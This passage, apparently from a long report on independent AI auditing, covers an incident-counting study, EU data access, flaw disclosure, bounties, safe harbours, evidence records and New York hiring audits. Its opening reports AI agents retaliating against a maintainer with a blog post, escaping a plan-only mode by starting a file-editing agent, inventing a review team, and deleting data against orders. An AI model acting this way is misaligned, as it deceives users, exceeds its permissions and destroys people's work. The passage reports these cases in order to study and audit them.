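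The incident that scored 8 involved an agent that proposed a change to matplotlib, a widely used programming library. When the maintainer, Scott Shambaugh, rejected the change, the agent published a blog post accusing him of prejudice. The agent's owner later released its instructions, which contained nothing explicitly designed to cause this. In another case, Google's Gemini was in a mode that allowed it only to make plans, but it reportedly started a second agent with permission to edit files. Grok, the chatbot on X, reportedly spent months giving a user ticket numbers and waiting times for a review team that didn't exist.

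The number of incidents rose 4.9-fold, from 65 in the first month to 319 in the last. Posts that passed pre-screening, which the researchers used to measure how much people were discussing the subject, rose only 1.7-fold, from 31,159 to 53,449. Posts combining AI with any negative reaction rose 1.3-fold. More discussion on X therefore doesn't explain the whole increase in incidents.

#### How reliable is the count?

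To check the scoring, two experts independently rated 52 posts, and the researchers compared their ratings with those of nine language models. They measured agreement using a version of Cohen's kappa that penalises large disagreements more than small ones. The experts' agreement with each other was 0.70. Of the models, Claude Opus 4.6 agreed most closely with the experts' joint score (0.77), and it gave very similar scores when the researchers repeated the test.

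That is a good result for a small sample, but it is weak evidence about false alarms. So few posts deserve a high score that even a tiny error rate would matter. If the model wrongly passed one worthless post in 400, about 460 of the 895 posts would be mistakes, and 52 posts are too few to measure an error rate that low. The researchers could check this fairly easily by having experts read a few hundred of the 895, chosen at random. They also used the same 52 posts to pick the best of nine models and to calculate its score, so the 0.77 is probably slightly too high.

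Merging posts about the same incident was hard. The software correctly combined 112 posts about one agent that deleted a user's emails despite repeated orders to stop. But it also combined six unrelated cases of Claude deleting people's data, which the researchers separated by hand. For the coding platform Replit, the researchers seem to have split the posts too finely. They counted five posts as five incidents, although their own notes describe one as a round-up of several agents' failures and two as later reports of events already on the list. The deleted database among them also appears to be the one from July 2025, months before the study began. A few errors like these barely affect a total of 698, but they show that an old event can look new because the dates are those of the posts.

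People who post on X are not typical AI users. Many are programmers or enthusiasts, so coding agents are over-represented, and a patient who receives strange medical advice may never post about it. Professionals often can't share transcripts from work. The researchers acknowledge these limits and don't use their figures to estimate how common scheming is. A stable bias wouldn't distort the trend, but the bias may have changed over time, since people can learn from a few viral stories to recognise this behaviour and post better screenshots of it.

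Some of the screenshots may also be fake. The scoring model was supposed to mark down jokes, adverts and implausible claims, but it can't detect a careful forgery. Links to conversations on the AI company's own site are much better evidence, and a follow-up study could report these separately or ask people for the original files. Fakes could explain the increase only if they had multiplied faster than genuine posts, and there is no evidence on whether they did.

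The most serious objection is that many more people were using agents by March. OpenClaw, a popular free agent framework, came out during the study, as did several models built for long independent tasks. If the use of agents also grew 4.9 times, the risk per task didn't change. The comparison with other posts doesn't answer this objection, because it measures how much people talk about AI, not how much work they give it. Shaffer Shane and colleagues say that wider use, more capable models, changes in reporting and a greater tendency to scheme could all have contributed to the increase.

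They are equally cautious about inferring motive. In one case, Claude Code deleted a production system that held two and a half years of students' work. A system can do that without any hidden goal if it misinterprets an instruction.

I think the study's method works for finding cases but not for measuring risk. It found many incidents that the AI Incident Database had missed, and a developer could use them to design tests for the behaviour. The same method should work for other harms that people photograph, such as dangerous medical answers. But nobody can tell whether agents are becoming less trustworthy without knowing how many tasks they perform, and only the companies have those figures.

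### Data access under the Digital Services Act

European law now gives outsiders a claim to some of what companies hold. Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act applies to online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. These services must give researchers data for studying "systemic risks", which Peers (2026), in *Digital Services Act*, lists as including illegal content and harm to elections, children and people's health. There are two routes:

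| | Public data, Article 40(12) | Non-public data, Article 40(4) |
|---|---|---|
| What researchers can request | Anything users can see on the service | Internal records, such as the results of tests on new features |
| Who can apply | Researchers without commercial interests, with or without a university post | Researchers at academic institutions who pass a vetting process |
| Who decides | The company | The regulator in the EU country where the company is based |
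| In effect since | 2023 | October 2025 |

In December 2025 the European Commission issued the first fine under the Digital Services Act. It fined X €120 million, of which €40 million was for obstructing researchers who requested public data. *What the X Fine Reveals About Data Access Under Article 40* (Marsh and Seiling, 2026) describes what the Commission found in X's internal documents. X approved nobody for the first five months. In May 2024 it accepted 4.7% of applications, and it could name only three employees who assessed them, all part-time. The Commission also ruled that X couldn't charge researchers, turn them away for living outside the EU or forbid them by contract to scrape public posts.

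The Commission accepted X's plan to correct this in July 2026, although a board of national regulators had judged it "overall inadequate". X promised free access, faster decisions and terms that no longer prohibit eligible researchers from scraping. As Bekavac and Palmieri point out, X did not promise to stop blocking scrapers by technical means, and nobody has defined the "appropriate volumes of data" it must provide. X is also trying to overturn the fine, and the American government is joining the challenge, according to Law360's *US Backs Elon Musk In €120M EU Digital Transparency Case*.

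The route to non-public data has produced almost nothing so far. *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (European Commission, 2026) reports that national regulators had received 49 applications by 19 May 2026, some about AI features. They had approved none by mid-September, according to *Making Meaningful Use of the EU’s Digital Services Act* (Bruns, 2026), which contains notes on a talk by the data researcher Katrin Weller. Applicants need a data management plan, a privacy assessment and secure storage, and must file a separate application for every platform. In *If at first you don’t succeed*, Goanta and Iamnitchi (2026) describe how their own request was rejected and what other researchers should know before they apply.

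The bottleneck is partly in Ireland, because the Irish regulator, Coimisiún na Meán (2025), was responsible for 15 of the 25 services that the Act then covered. The procedure's first year is a poor guide to how it will work later, and future applicants will learn what to write from the reasons given for refusals. But anybody who needs evidence this year should plan to get it another way.

The Act has recently begun to apply to chatbots. On 31 August 2026 the Commission classed ChatGPT as a very large search engine, because it can search the web. According to *ChatGPT Is Now A "Very Large Online Search Engine" In The EU* (Southern, 2026), OpenAI had reported about 159.1 million monthly users of that function in the EU. OpenAI has until January 2027 to meet the additional duties, according to the European Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*.

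The route to public data will probably reveal little about ChatGPT, because most of what it does happens in private conversations. Researchers might use the other route to ask how often users show signs of distress and how the chatbot responds. OpenAI has so far published such figures only when it chose to. Neither route covers smaller systems like the pharmacy's chatbot, which will never have 45 million users, or tenant-screening software, which isn't an online platform.

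### Whether official access helps or traps auditors

The auditors Ojewale and colleagues interviewed disagreed about whether access provided by companies is worth having. One civil society auditor wanted data from platforms and permission to run controlled experiments with it. Only a company can supply some of the most useful facts, including how many people used a feature, what its own tests found and which version of a system was running when something went wrong.

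The journalist who called inside access a trap expected the European rules to disappoint. The journalist said that when the law has required platforms to open an interface, they have "somehow always made it impossible to do real accountability". Because the company chooses what to include, researchers may publish reassuring results without knowing what was missing. The journalist would prefer an exemption from American computer-crime law for people who collect data themselves. If there had to be an official interface, the journalist wanted it to let outsiders test the live system with different profiles and locations.

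The evidence since then supports much of this suspicion. X rejected nearly everyone until the Commission intervened, and the Instagram and TikTok interfaces lacked many of the posts an investigator would most want to see. Bekavac and Palmieri could measure these gaps only because they had collected their own copy of what users saw. Official data are much less likely to mislead a researcher who has something to compare them with, and Weller likewise recommends combining official data with scraping and data donation.

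The same comparison would be a good test of X's promises. The company has until about January 2027 to carry out its plan, and an independent auditor will then check the work. Bekavac and Palmieri want the auditor to compare what X gives researchers with what it shows its users, not just confirm that X has an application form and no longer charges a fee.

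## Reporting flaws to developers, and legal protection for outside researchers

An investigator who has shown that the pharmacy chatbot doubles the dose for weights in pounds still has to get the flaw fixed. Software security handles this through a process called coordinated disclosure. The person who finds a flaw reports it privately to the software's maker, which confirms it and prepares a fix, usually by a deadline because the company could otherwise delay a fix indefinitely. Then the finder or the company publishes the details, so that customers know they need the update and other programmers can avoid the same mistake. If many companies share the flaw, a coordinator such as the CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University can contact them all. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) cites research showing that disclosure greatly sped up companies' fixes.

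Reporting a flaw to the developer before publishing it can work for AI. In late 2023, researchers asked OpenAI's model GPT-3.5 to repeat certain words a thousand times, and it began to print personal information from its training data, including parts of phone numbers and email addresses. According to *Researchers Propose a Better Way to Report Dangerous AI Flaws* (2025), they worked with OpenAI to make sure the flaw was fixed before they published it. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) describes a less successful case, in which a team told several companies how a single invisible change to a text could mislead their language software, but most of the companies did not fix the problem at the time.

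### Why AI flaws fit the routine badly

An ordinary software bug tends to appear the same way every time, but a flaw in a chatbot may appear only some of the time. If a chatbot gives a dangerous answer in three conversations out of 100, a developer who tries the question ten times has about a 74% chance of seeing nothing wrong. Confirming a fix is just as hard. After 50 good answers in a row, the true failure rate could still be about 6%. It takes roughly 3,000 good answers in a row to show with 95% confidence that the rate is below one in 1,000. Outsiders often can't tell which version of a model they are testing, so a flaw that disappears may come back.

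Different companies' models also tend to share flaws because developers train similar models on similar data, so an attack that works on one chatbot will often work on its competitors. Some flaws, such as a chatbot's tendency to flatter people, are harder to fix than ordinary software bugs because nobody can trace them to a faulty line of code.

Transluce, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, therefore has two sets of rules in its *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, last updated in August 2026. It generally reports a security vulnerability to the developer first and publishes within 60 days. It decides case by case whether to give notice of a "behavioural flaw", such as sycophancy or the sexual grooming of minors. It considers whether a specific fix exists, whether the developer is likely to make that fix in time, and whether secrecy would help or harm the public. The pharmacy deserves only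 a few days' notice by these criteria, because learning about the wrong doses would help parents a lot and attackers little.

### A standard report and a centre to pass it on

"In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough" (2025) sets out the most developed proposal for AI. Two of its 34 authors, Longpre and Appel (2025), summarise it in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*. Researchers would fill in a standard flaw report. Developers would accept reports about safety and trustworthiness as well as security, and promise not to sue people who test in good faith. A new Disclosure Coordination Center would send each report to every affected company and, after a delay, to the public.

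The table shows how the investigator might fill in the report, using the proposed fields and some that Longpre and colleagues added later. The entries are invented.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| System, version and means of access | The pharmacy chain's website chatbot; version unknown |
| Time and session | 3 November 2026, with links to the saved conversations |
| Description | Doubles the dose of a children's painkiller when the weight is in pounds |
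| Steps to reproduce | Two questions, word for word, each in 50 new sessions |
| Frequency | 48 of 50 answers wrong in pounds, none of 50 in kilograms |
| Policy violated | The chain's promise that the chatbot follows the dosing label |
| Harm and people affected | Physical harm to children |
| Has harm already occurred? | One family says so |
| Could somebody exploit it on purpose? | Unlikely |
| Plans to publish | In seven days |

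The investigator sends this to the chain and to the centre. The chain stops the chatbot from answering dosing questions that afternoon. The centre learns that the chatbot runs on software from a supplier that serves four other pharmacies, and asks all four to try the same 100 questions. Two find the same fault. The supplier corrects how its software converts pounds, and the investigator repeats the test with several thousand conversations before publishing. Without the centre, the investigator would have had to find the supplier and the other pharmacies alone, and the chain would have had little reason to help its competitors.

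### What developers and platforms have adopted

The closest thing to such a centre is FLARE-AI, a website that some of the same researchers launched in July 2026. People reporting a flaw answer whether it has already caused harm and whether someone could exploit it, then see only the relevant questions. Six fields are compulsory. They can download the finished report or choose which developers, security agencies and incident databases should get it. Telling a dozen organisations separately could take a day or more, according to *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* (Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre, 2026). But at its launch the site was still a demonstration and delivered reports to only a few organisations that had agreed to receive them. Staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google advised on the design, but their advice doesn't commit those companies to act on the reports.

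Longpre and colleagues also compared 12 existing reporting systems. One OpenAI form has seven fields, while a form from MITRE, a nonprofit that runs research centres for the US government, has 53. Only three of the 12 systems let people report anonymously. The researchers found little evidence that developers share reports with competitors, even when the flaw probably affects them too.

Piao and colleagues reviewed the disclosure policies of 264 AI vendors in 2025 and found that 36% had no public channel for reports and only 18% mentioned AI flaws. Some form of safe harbour appeared in 67% of the policies that mentioned AI and 18% of the other policies. Overall, about one vendor in five offered it. They counted nine companies, including Google, Microsoft, Meta and Anthropic, that actively supported AI flaw reports.

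In January 2026 HackerOne (2026), a company that runs reporting programmes for others, published a standard safe harbour for AI research. A company that adopts it promises to waive some of its terms of service, to support researchers if a third party makes a claim against them, and not to take legal action itself. HackerOne names several large customers in its announcement but doesn't say that any of them has adopted the safe harbour.

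### Bounties

Some companies pay for reports of flaws. In 2021 Twitter held a contest to find harms in its photo-cropping software, after users complained that it favoured white faces. Twitter published the code and offered a first prize of $3,500. The winner, Bogdan Kulynych, altered artificial faces until the software rated them more important, and found that this often made them slimmer, younger and lighter-skinned. The contest was a one-off, and Twitter dismissed most of the team behind it after Elon Musk bought the company in 2022.

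The larger rewards since then have mostly been for security. In 2024 Anthropic offered people it invited up to $15,000 for a "universal jailbreak", a way of phrasing requests that gets a model to break many of its rules. Google's AI programme of October 2025 offered up to $20,000 before bonuses. Piao and colleagues found 33 bounty programmes with public rewards for AI flaws. Twenty paid the same for AI flaws as for other software flaws, nine paid more than they did for most other software flaws, and four paid less.

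Their count of what the policies accept shows how much these programmes leave out:

| Type of flaw | Times in scope | Times out of scope |
|---|---|---|
| Access to data without permission | 9 | 0 |
| Model extraction (copying a model by querying it) | 9 | 1 |
| Prompt injection (hiding instructions in what the system reads) | 10 | 4 |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
| Jailbreaking | 3 | 8 |
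| Hallucination (invented facts) | 1 | 6 |

The companies reliably accept reports of flaws that threaten their own property or their customers' accounts. The pharmacy's wrong doses would at best be classed as "harmful output". The companies' reasons for excluding flaws included the lack of a security impact and the difficulty of reproducing the problem. Google argued that a jailbreak only "impacts a user's own session". These are fair reasons for a security team, which can't patch a model's tendency to make things up. But Piao and colleagues examined 320 public incidents linked to these vendors and found that most concerned content safety, which the policies cover least well.

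Bounties are also badly suited to finding patterns because, as Dai and colleagues note, they usually settle one report at a time. A programme typically pays the first person to report a flaw and closes later reports as duplicates, even though fifty duplicates would be good evidence that the flaw is common. A rejected loan applicant who can't see anyone else's result has nothing to submit. FLARE-AI doesn't solve this problem, because it stores no reports centrally and leaves any counting to the recipients.

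A 2024 exercise at DEF CON, a hacker conference, came closer to rewarding evidence of a tendency. Hundreds of participants received a statement of what a model was for, wrote reports with statistical evidence that it fell short, and could take disputes to an independent panel. A company could copy this fairly easily, but it would need staff to read the reports. Companies are now struggling with the volume of reports even from ordinary bounties. *GitHub restructures bug bounty program following flood of AI-generated reports* (Hale, 2026) describes how GitHub split its programme into a public and a private scheme.

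### Terms of service and computer-crime law

Outsiders who test a system uninvited often break its terms of service, which may forbid automated data collection or reverse engineering. The simplest penalty is an account ban, which a developer can impose without going to court and which can end a study immediately. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers*, Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre (2024) argue that the implied threat of a ban already discourages safety research.

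American researchers have also feared prosecution under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a 1986 law against accessing computers without authorisation. In *Sandvig v. Barr*, Christian Sandvig and other researchers wanted to create fictitious profiles on job websites to test for discrimination. A federal judge ruled in March 2020 that merely breaking a website's terms was not a crime under the Act, then dismissed the case because the researchers no longer had reason to fear prosecution. The ruling doesn't bind other courts, but in 2021 the Supreme Court also read the Act narrowly in *Van Buren v. United States*. The Justice Department announced in 2022 that it would not charge people for good-faith security research.

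That leaves at least two gaps. Companies can still sue under the Act, and a policy about "security research" may not cover someone who tests a chatbot for bias or bad medical advice. State legislatures haven't closed these gaps. *What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research* (Disclose.io, 2026) examined ten bills on the most advanced AI models and found that none included a safe harbour for AI-assisted security research.

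Possessing sexual images of children can be a crime, even if an AI system made them, and a company that offers researchers a safe harbour can't waive criminal law. FLARE-AI therefore asks about such material at the start and directs people to the proper authorities instead of accepting it.

### Retaliation by companies and governments

Outside researchers have reason to fear being shut out. In August 2021, Facebook cut off the New York University researchers who were collecting adverts from volunteers through their Ad Observer extension. It said it had to protect users' privacy under an earlier settlement with the Federal Trade Commission. The commission replied publicly that the settlement allowed exceptions for good-faith research in the public interest. The dispute never reached court, so no judge has ruled on Facebook's argument.

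X sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate in July 2023, accusing the nonprofit of a "scare campaign" to drive away advertisers. It also claimed that the group had broken X's terms by scraping posts. A federal judge in California dismissed the suit in March 2024, writing that it was "about punishing the Defendants for their speech", as Kolodny reported in *Lawsuit filed by Elon Musk's X against non-profit CCDH thrown out*. X said it would appeal. The decision is encouraging for researchers, but it doesn't give anyone a general right to scrape, and a small organisation may not survive the legal costs, even if it wins. Companies can also sue in other countries. In December 2025 an American appeals court lifted an order that had blocked X's suit in Ireland against another critic, Media Matters, as Varona (2025) reported in *X Can Still Sue Media Matters In Ireland, 9th Circ. Rules*.

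Foreign researchers face a separate risk from the American government. Secretary of State Marco Rubio announced visa restrictions in May 2025 as a measure against "censorship". That December the State Department barred five Europeans, among them Imran Ahmed, the British head of the Center for Countering Digital Hate, and the two leaders of HateAid, a German group that helps victims of online abuse. A coalition of researchers sued in March 2026, as Bloomberg Law reported in *State Department Sued Over Visa Policy Tied to Social Media Work* (2026). On 14 July a federal judge blocked enforcement of the policy until the case ends, according to Ars Technica (2026), but a researcher planning several years of work in the United States can't rely on that temporary order.

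### How far a safe harbour should go

Companies have reason to hesitate, because a researcher who looks for leaks may see other customers' data. HackerOne's *Safe Harbor FAQ* notes that some privacy laws are unclear about when this becomes a reportable breach, and suggests that authorising the research in advance may help to distinguish it from one. The concern is strong for data donation but hardly applies to the pharmacy test, in which the parent and child are invented.

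Misuse is the harder problem, because a request for instructions to make a nerve agent could come from someone testing a chatbot's safeguards or someone planning an attack, and the company sees the same words. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024) distinguishes a legal promise companies could make not to sue researchers from a technical promise not to close their accounts. I think the legal promise should be available to everyone, because a court can examine a person's conduct afterwards and refuse to protect an extortionist. The technical promise is riskier for dangerous subjects, since the company would have to leave an account open while it found out whether the user was a genuine researcher. For those subjects, researchers could register beforehand, with a university or another independent body vouching for them.

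The independent body matters because the company has an interest in whether research is judged to be in good faith. The 2024 proposal's most important condition is that companies must not make that judgment at their "sole discretion", as Meta's and Anthropic's policies then allowed.

Even a good safe harbour covers only the systems of the company that offers it. The pharmacy chain can promise not to sue, but it can't make that promise for its supplier, so the investigator needs a promise from both. Companies that refuse may learn about their flaws late. Transluce, for example, reserves the right to publish without first warning companies that offer no safe harbour or have repeatedly retaliated against researchers.

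## Recording findings so that others can use them

A company that has promised not to sue can still ignore a finding, and the investigator then needs a regulator, a court or another auditor to take it up. None of them saw the original test, and the company may have updated the system since, so they have to judge the finding from the record the investigator kept.

A regulator has to establish which company ran the system, where and when, before deciding whether any law applies. A judge wants to know that the evidence is genuine and that somebody can testify about how they obtained it. To repeat the test, a second auditor wants the exact inputs and procedure, including those from attempts in which nothing went wrong.

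### From complaint to record

In an invented example, a woman writes to a nonprofit about a chain of shops:

> I've applied for supervisor jobs there six times and their AI bins my CV within minutes. I took 18 months off when my daughter was born and it obviously hates mothers. Somebody should look into it.

Her message is a good reason to investigate, but a regulator could do little with it. She gives no dates, and she can't know whether software rejected her or whether applicants without a gap did better. The nonprofit therefore sends the chain pairs of invented applicants and writes up the result:

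| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| System and version | The chain's online application page, with screening software from an outside supplier; the page's code names release 7.3 |
| Dates and place | 2 to 20 November 2026, shops in Illinois |
| Investigators | Two named staff members; a foundation paid for the work |
| Inputs | 200 pairs of CVs with equal qualifications and total experience; one of each pair has an 18-month gap for parental leave |
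| Sampling | One pair for every supervisor vacancy the chain advertised in that period; a coin toss decided which CV went first |
| Outputs | Rejection within ten minutes for 62 CVs with the gap and 31 without. In 40 pairs the chain rejected only the CV with the gap, in nine only the other |
| Role of the software | Probable, since 35 of the 93 rejections came between midnight and 5 a.m. |
| Uncertainty | A difference of 15.5 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of 9 to 22; one employer and one kind of job |
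| People harmed | Applicants who have taken parental leave, probably mostly women; number unknown |
| Severity | Loss of a chance at a job; no physical harm |
| Evidence | All CVs, emails and screen recordings; a law firm has held a list of file hashes since 21 November |
| Company's response | Told on 23 November. The supplier says its customers decide how much recent experience counts. The chain hasn't replied |
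| Remedy sought | Stop penalising parental leave, reassess the real applicants whom release 7.3 rejected, and tell them the outcome |

The sampling entry matters because an investigator who sent 2,000 pairs and reported only the most striking 200 could get a similar result by chance. The supplier's reply matters because, if the chain chose the setting, a complaint that names only the supplier may go to the wrong company. The record still doesn't prove why the chain rejected the woman who complained, and a lawyer acting for her would need her own file.

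### Preserving the evidence

War-crimes investigators have worked out the most careful rules for keeping digital evidence, because the posts and videos they rely on often disappear and defendants call them fakes. The *Berkeley Protocol*, written by the United Nations human rights office (OHCHR) and UC Berkeley's law school, sets standards for investigations that use public online material. According to the protocol, prosecutors must typically establish an item's authenticity and its chain of custody, the history of who has held it. An online guide, *Berkeley Protocol* (2025), divides the work into six phases: online inquiry, preliminary assessment, collection, preservation, verification and analysis.

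For the hiring test, collection and preservation might go like this:

1. When a rejection arrives, a staff member saves the original email with its hidden routing data, not just a screenshot. For a web page, they save the address, the underlying code and an image of the whole page, and note the time and the account they used.
2. A program computes a hash of each file, which works like a fingerprint. The common SHA-256 method gives a string of 64 characters, and changing one comma in the file gives a completely different string.
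3. The nonprofit sends the list of hashes to an outsider the same day, such as a law firm or a time-stamping service.
4. Staff lock the originals away and work on copies. A log shows who handled each original, when and why.
5. Before sharing anything, they remove personal details from a copy, hash that copy as well, and list what they removed and the reason.

A matching hash shows only that a file hasn't changed since somebody computed the hash. If a staff member forged an email beforehand, its hash would still match. Sending out the list of hashes early leaves less time for tampering.

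Redaction can fail in ways that are easy to miss. A black box over a name in a PDF may leave the text underneath, where anyone can copy it. Replacing a phone number with its hash doesn't hide it, because a computer can hash every possible number and find the match.

The Engine Room's *Resources for Human Rights Documenters* explains that the International Criminal Court's technical protocol requires a chronological chain of custody, the identity of the source, and the original author and recipient. A consumer agency will probably accept much less detail, but investigators seldom know at the start where a case will end up.

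The Berkeley Protocol deals with material that already exists online, whereas someone testing an AI system creates new material. Because a chatbot's answers vary, an auditor should keep every run, not only those that went badly, with the full wording and any settings.

### Three formats compared

Findings are hard to combine when every investigator records them on a different form. For AI incidents, the OECD offers a common form that governments can adapt to their own laws. Perset, Aranda and Rispal (2025), in *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents*, started with 88 possible criteria from four existing schemes, including the AI Incident Database and a portal for product recalls. They kept ten that appeared in at least three of the schemes and added 19 others, for a total of 29.

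Only seven of the 29 fields are mandatory: a title, a description, the AI system's link to the incident, information about the person reporting, supporting material, severity and type of harm. The date, the country, the organisations involved and the system's name and version are all optional. Somebody could therefore file a complete report about a chatbot without naming it. This makes reporting easier for a patient who doesn't know what software the hospital uses, but a regulator can't group such reports by product. Perset and colleagues do allow other organisations to make more fields mandatory.

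Dixon and Frase (2025), in *AI Incidents*, propose standard contents for compulsory reports, which they say voluntary and citizen reports should also follow. Their list includes the harm, the circumstances of the event and technical data about the system.

Audit reports under the EU's Digital Services Act assess whether a platform has met its legal duties. Article 37 requires the auditor to name the platform and the period, declare any interests, describe the methods and main findings, and give an opinion that is "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative". Unless the opinion is positive, the auditor must recommend specific measures and a timetable. The platform then has a month to explain in a second report how it will carry them out, or why it won't. No other format described here specifies so clearly where to record the remedy and the company's reply. But because the opinion is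 about compliance, the report needn't identify anyone the platform hurt.

The table compares these two formats with the summaries that New York City requires from employers that use hiring software.

| Item | OECD incident report | Digital Services Act audit | New York hiring audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| System | Name and version optional | Platform | Software, with no version required |
| Date | Optional | Period of the audit | Date of the audit and of the software's first use |
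| Method and sampling | Optional steps to reproduce the incident | Required | Source of the data |
| People affected | Optional | No separate item | Results by sex and race |
| Severity | Required | Opinion on compliance | Ratios between groups |
| Company's response | Optional | Separate report | None |
| Remedy | Action already taken, optional | Recommendations, unless the opinion is positive | None |

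An OECD report covers an event, a European report covers a platform for a year, and a New York audit covers a piece of software at one or more employers. All three identify some kind of system and describe a problem or a result, but they contain little else that a computer could match. They have no shared serial number that a reader could use to see that they concern the same product. Severity ratings can't be converted either, because the OECD's scale runs from "hazard" to "disaster" and the MIT tracker's from "negligible" to "catastrophic".

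Some of the differences reflect real disagreement. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* notes that proposals for incident reporting have conflicting designs and policy goals. A form for warning the public needs to be short, while a form for finding the cause needs technical detail that only the company has. Matias and Zhang (2026) argue in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* that transparency will remain unreliable until there are standards for incident reports and for the analysis that follows an incident.

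### New York City's experiment with compulsory publication

Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has required employers that use certain hiring software to get an independent audit every year, post a summary on their website and notify applicants. The audit compares how often the software selects people of each sex and race, or scores them above the median. Each group's "impact ratio" is its rate divided by the highest rate of any group. If the software advances 50% of men and 40% of women, the ratio for women is 0.8. Under a rule of thumb called the four-fifths rule, American regulators treat a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign of discrimination, but the city's law sets no minimum.

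For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 students at Cornell University looked for these audits in October and November 2023. They searched for up to 30 minutes per employer, as a determined job seeker might. Among 391 employers, they found 18 with an audit report and 13 with a notice to applicants, including 11 with both. Of the 267 employers that were advertising jobs in New York, 14 had posted an audit.

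These figures don't show that the other employers broke the law. The law covers software only if the employer relies on the score alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule a human conclusion. Two employers could use identical software, and one would be exempt because its recruiters give the score a little less weight. An employer with no posted audit might also not use such software, or might have hidden the audit where the students didn't look. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether such an employer is breaking the law, a situation the researchers call "null compliance". Of the 26 employers that answered a follow-up enquiry, 23 said the law didn't apply to them.

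Employers also have a reason to hide bad results. If each day counts as one violation, the largest possible fine is $547,500 a year, and a discrimination lawsuit could cost far more. Auditors told researchers in a companion study that some clients had paid for an audit and then not posted it. Of the 386 impact ratios in the posted reports, only nine were below 0.8, although auditors in that study thought that many, perhaps most, tools on the market would fail the rule. Before the search began, one employer had taken down a report with ratios below 0.8. The students' sample came mainly from companies that hire Cornell graduates, so it provides little evidence about warehouses or restaurants.

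For *Auditing the Audits* (2025), Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues spent hundreds of hours searching and had found 44 reports containing 116 audits by November 2024. Employers often posted the new year's audit at the same web address as the previous one, which erased the older audit. The team began saving permanent copies, but it had to drop one report from its data because the report disappeared before anyone had properly preserved it.

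Many of the surviving reports lacked basic facts. 86% of the audits omitted the legally required date of the software's first use, and 62% didn't identify the job. Some reports from different employers contained identical results, apparently from the same analysis, so an applicant couldn't tell whether the figures related to a particular employer. In this larger collection, 53% of audits had at least one ratio below 0.8. This is compatible with the earlier count because a single audit can contain dozens of ratios.

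Most audits also lacked the race or sex of some applicants, and Gerchick and colleagues calculated how much this could matter. They took the extreme case in which every unidentified applicant belonged to one group:

- lowest possible rate = selected / (known applicants + unidentified applicants)
- highest possible rate = (selected + unidentified applicants) / (known applicants + unidentified applicants)

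Suppose the software selected 45 of 100 known Asian applicants and half of the most successful group, for a ratio of 0.9. If another 50 applicants gave no race and all of them were Asian, the true rate for Asian applicants could be anywhere from 30%, if none were selected, to 63%, if all were. The ratio would then range from 0.6 to about 1.27. Under this deliberately extreme assumption, 70% of the published ratios could have been below 0.8. When the team instead assumed that unidentified applicants resembled the others, the share fell to 28%, which still leaves a lot of doubt about reports that some vendors presented as proof of fairness.

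The retail chain in the invented example could have passed such an audit. It let through 69% of the applicants with a gap and 84.5% of the others, a ratio of 0.82, and the law doesn't require the audit to cover parental leave.

Enforcement was as weak as the reports. The New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, reviewed the city's consumer and worker protection department's work from July 2023 to June 2025. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the department had checked 32 companies' posted audits and found one problem, while the comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits. The staff also called the city's information line with test complaints, and 75% of the calls never reached the department. An operator told one caller to complain to the employer, according to Timko and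 Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*.

The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance, but this isn't reassuring because most complaints couldn't reach it. It fully accepted ten of the comptroller's 13 recommendations but declined to study why it received so few complaints or to set up a process for finding violations on its own initiative. Timko and Schmidt write for DCI, which sells these audits, but DLA Piper describes the main findings the same way.

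The department may now become more active. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026), a warning to the law firm's clients, describes a new commissioner, a larger budget and a research division, with algorithmic decisions among the priorities. More staff can check the posted audits, but the law still won't cover employers whose software falls outside its definition.

### Who controls what embedded assessors publish

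AI companies have recently begun letting outside assessors work inside their offices. These assessors can see records that are not available to the public, but the company has some say over what they publish.

On 15 October 2026, Anthropic gave six employees of METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, access similar to that of its own staff. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that METR will publish the results of its risk assessments. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic can't veto the assessors' conclusions. However, EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) notes that the company can require them to redact certain sensitive findings. Anthropic argues that some of the information could help malicious people or is commercially sensitive.

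OpenAI followed on 16 November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which covers four organisations: METR, Transluce, Apollo Research and Goodfire. The organisations publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. A delay can do as much damage as a redaction if customers start using a model before they can read about its problems.

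Redaction can also change a reader's impression without making any sentence false. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) gives an example from a report Anthropic issued in August. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, which METR read, the central estimate was just below two, and Anthropic thought the true figure was plausibly higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. Readers learned this only because METR could publish its own view, and they still couldn't check most of the evidence.

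Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models deceive their developers, negotiated a further protection, the right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work. Its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls this "meta-transparency". Without that right, a reader can't distinguish an assessor who found nothing from one who wasn't allowed to look. Apollo soon used it. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reports that by 4 December Apollo was saying OpenAI had narrowed the four-month pilot, perhaps so much that Apollo couldn't reach a definite conclusion. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that other researchers had already complained that the programme fell far short of the "employee level" access OpenAI's chief executive had promised.

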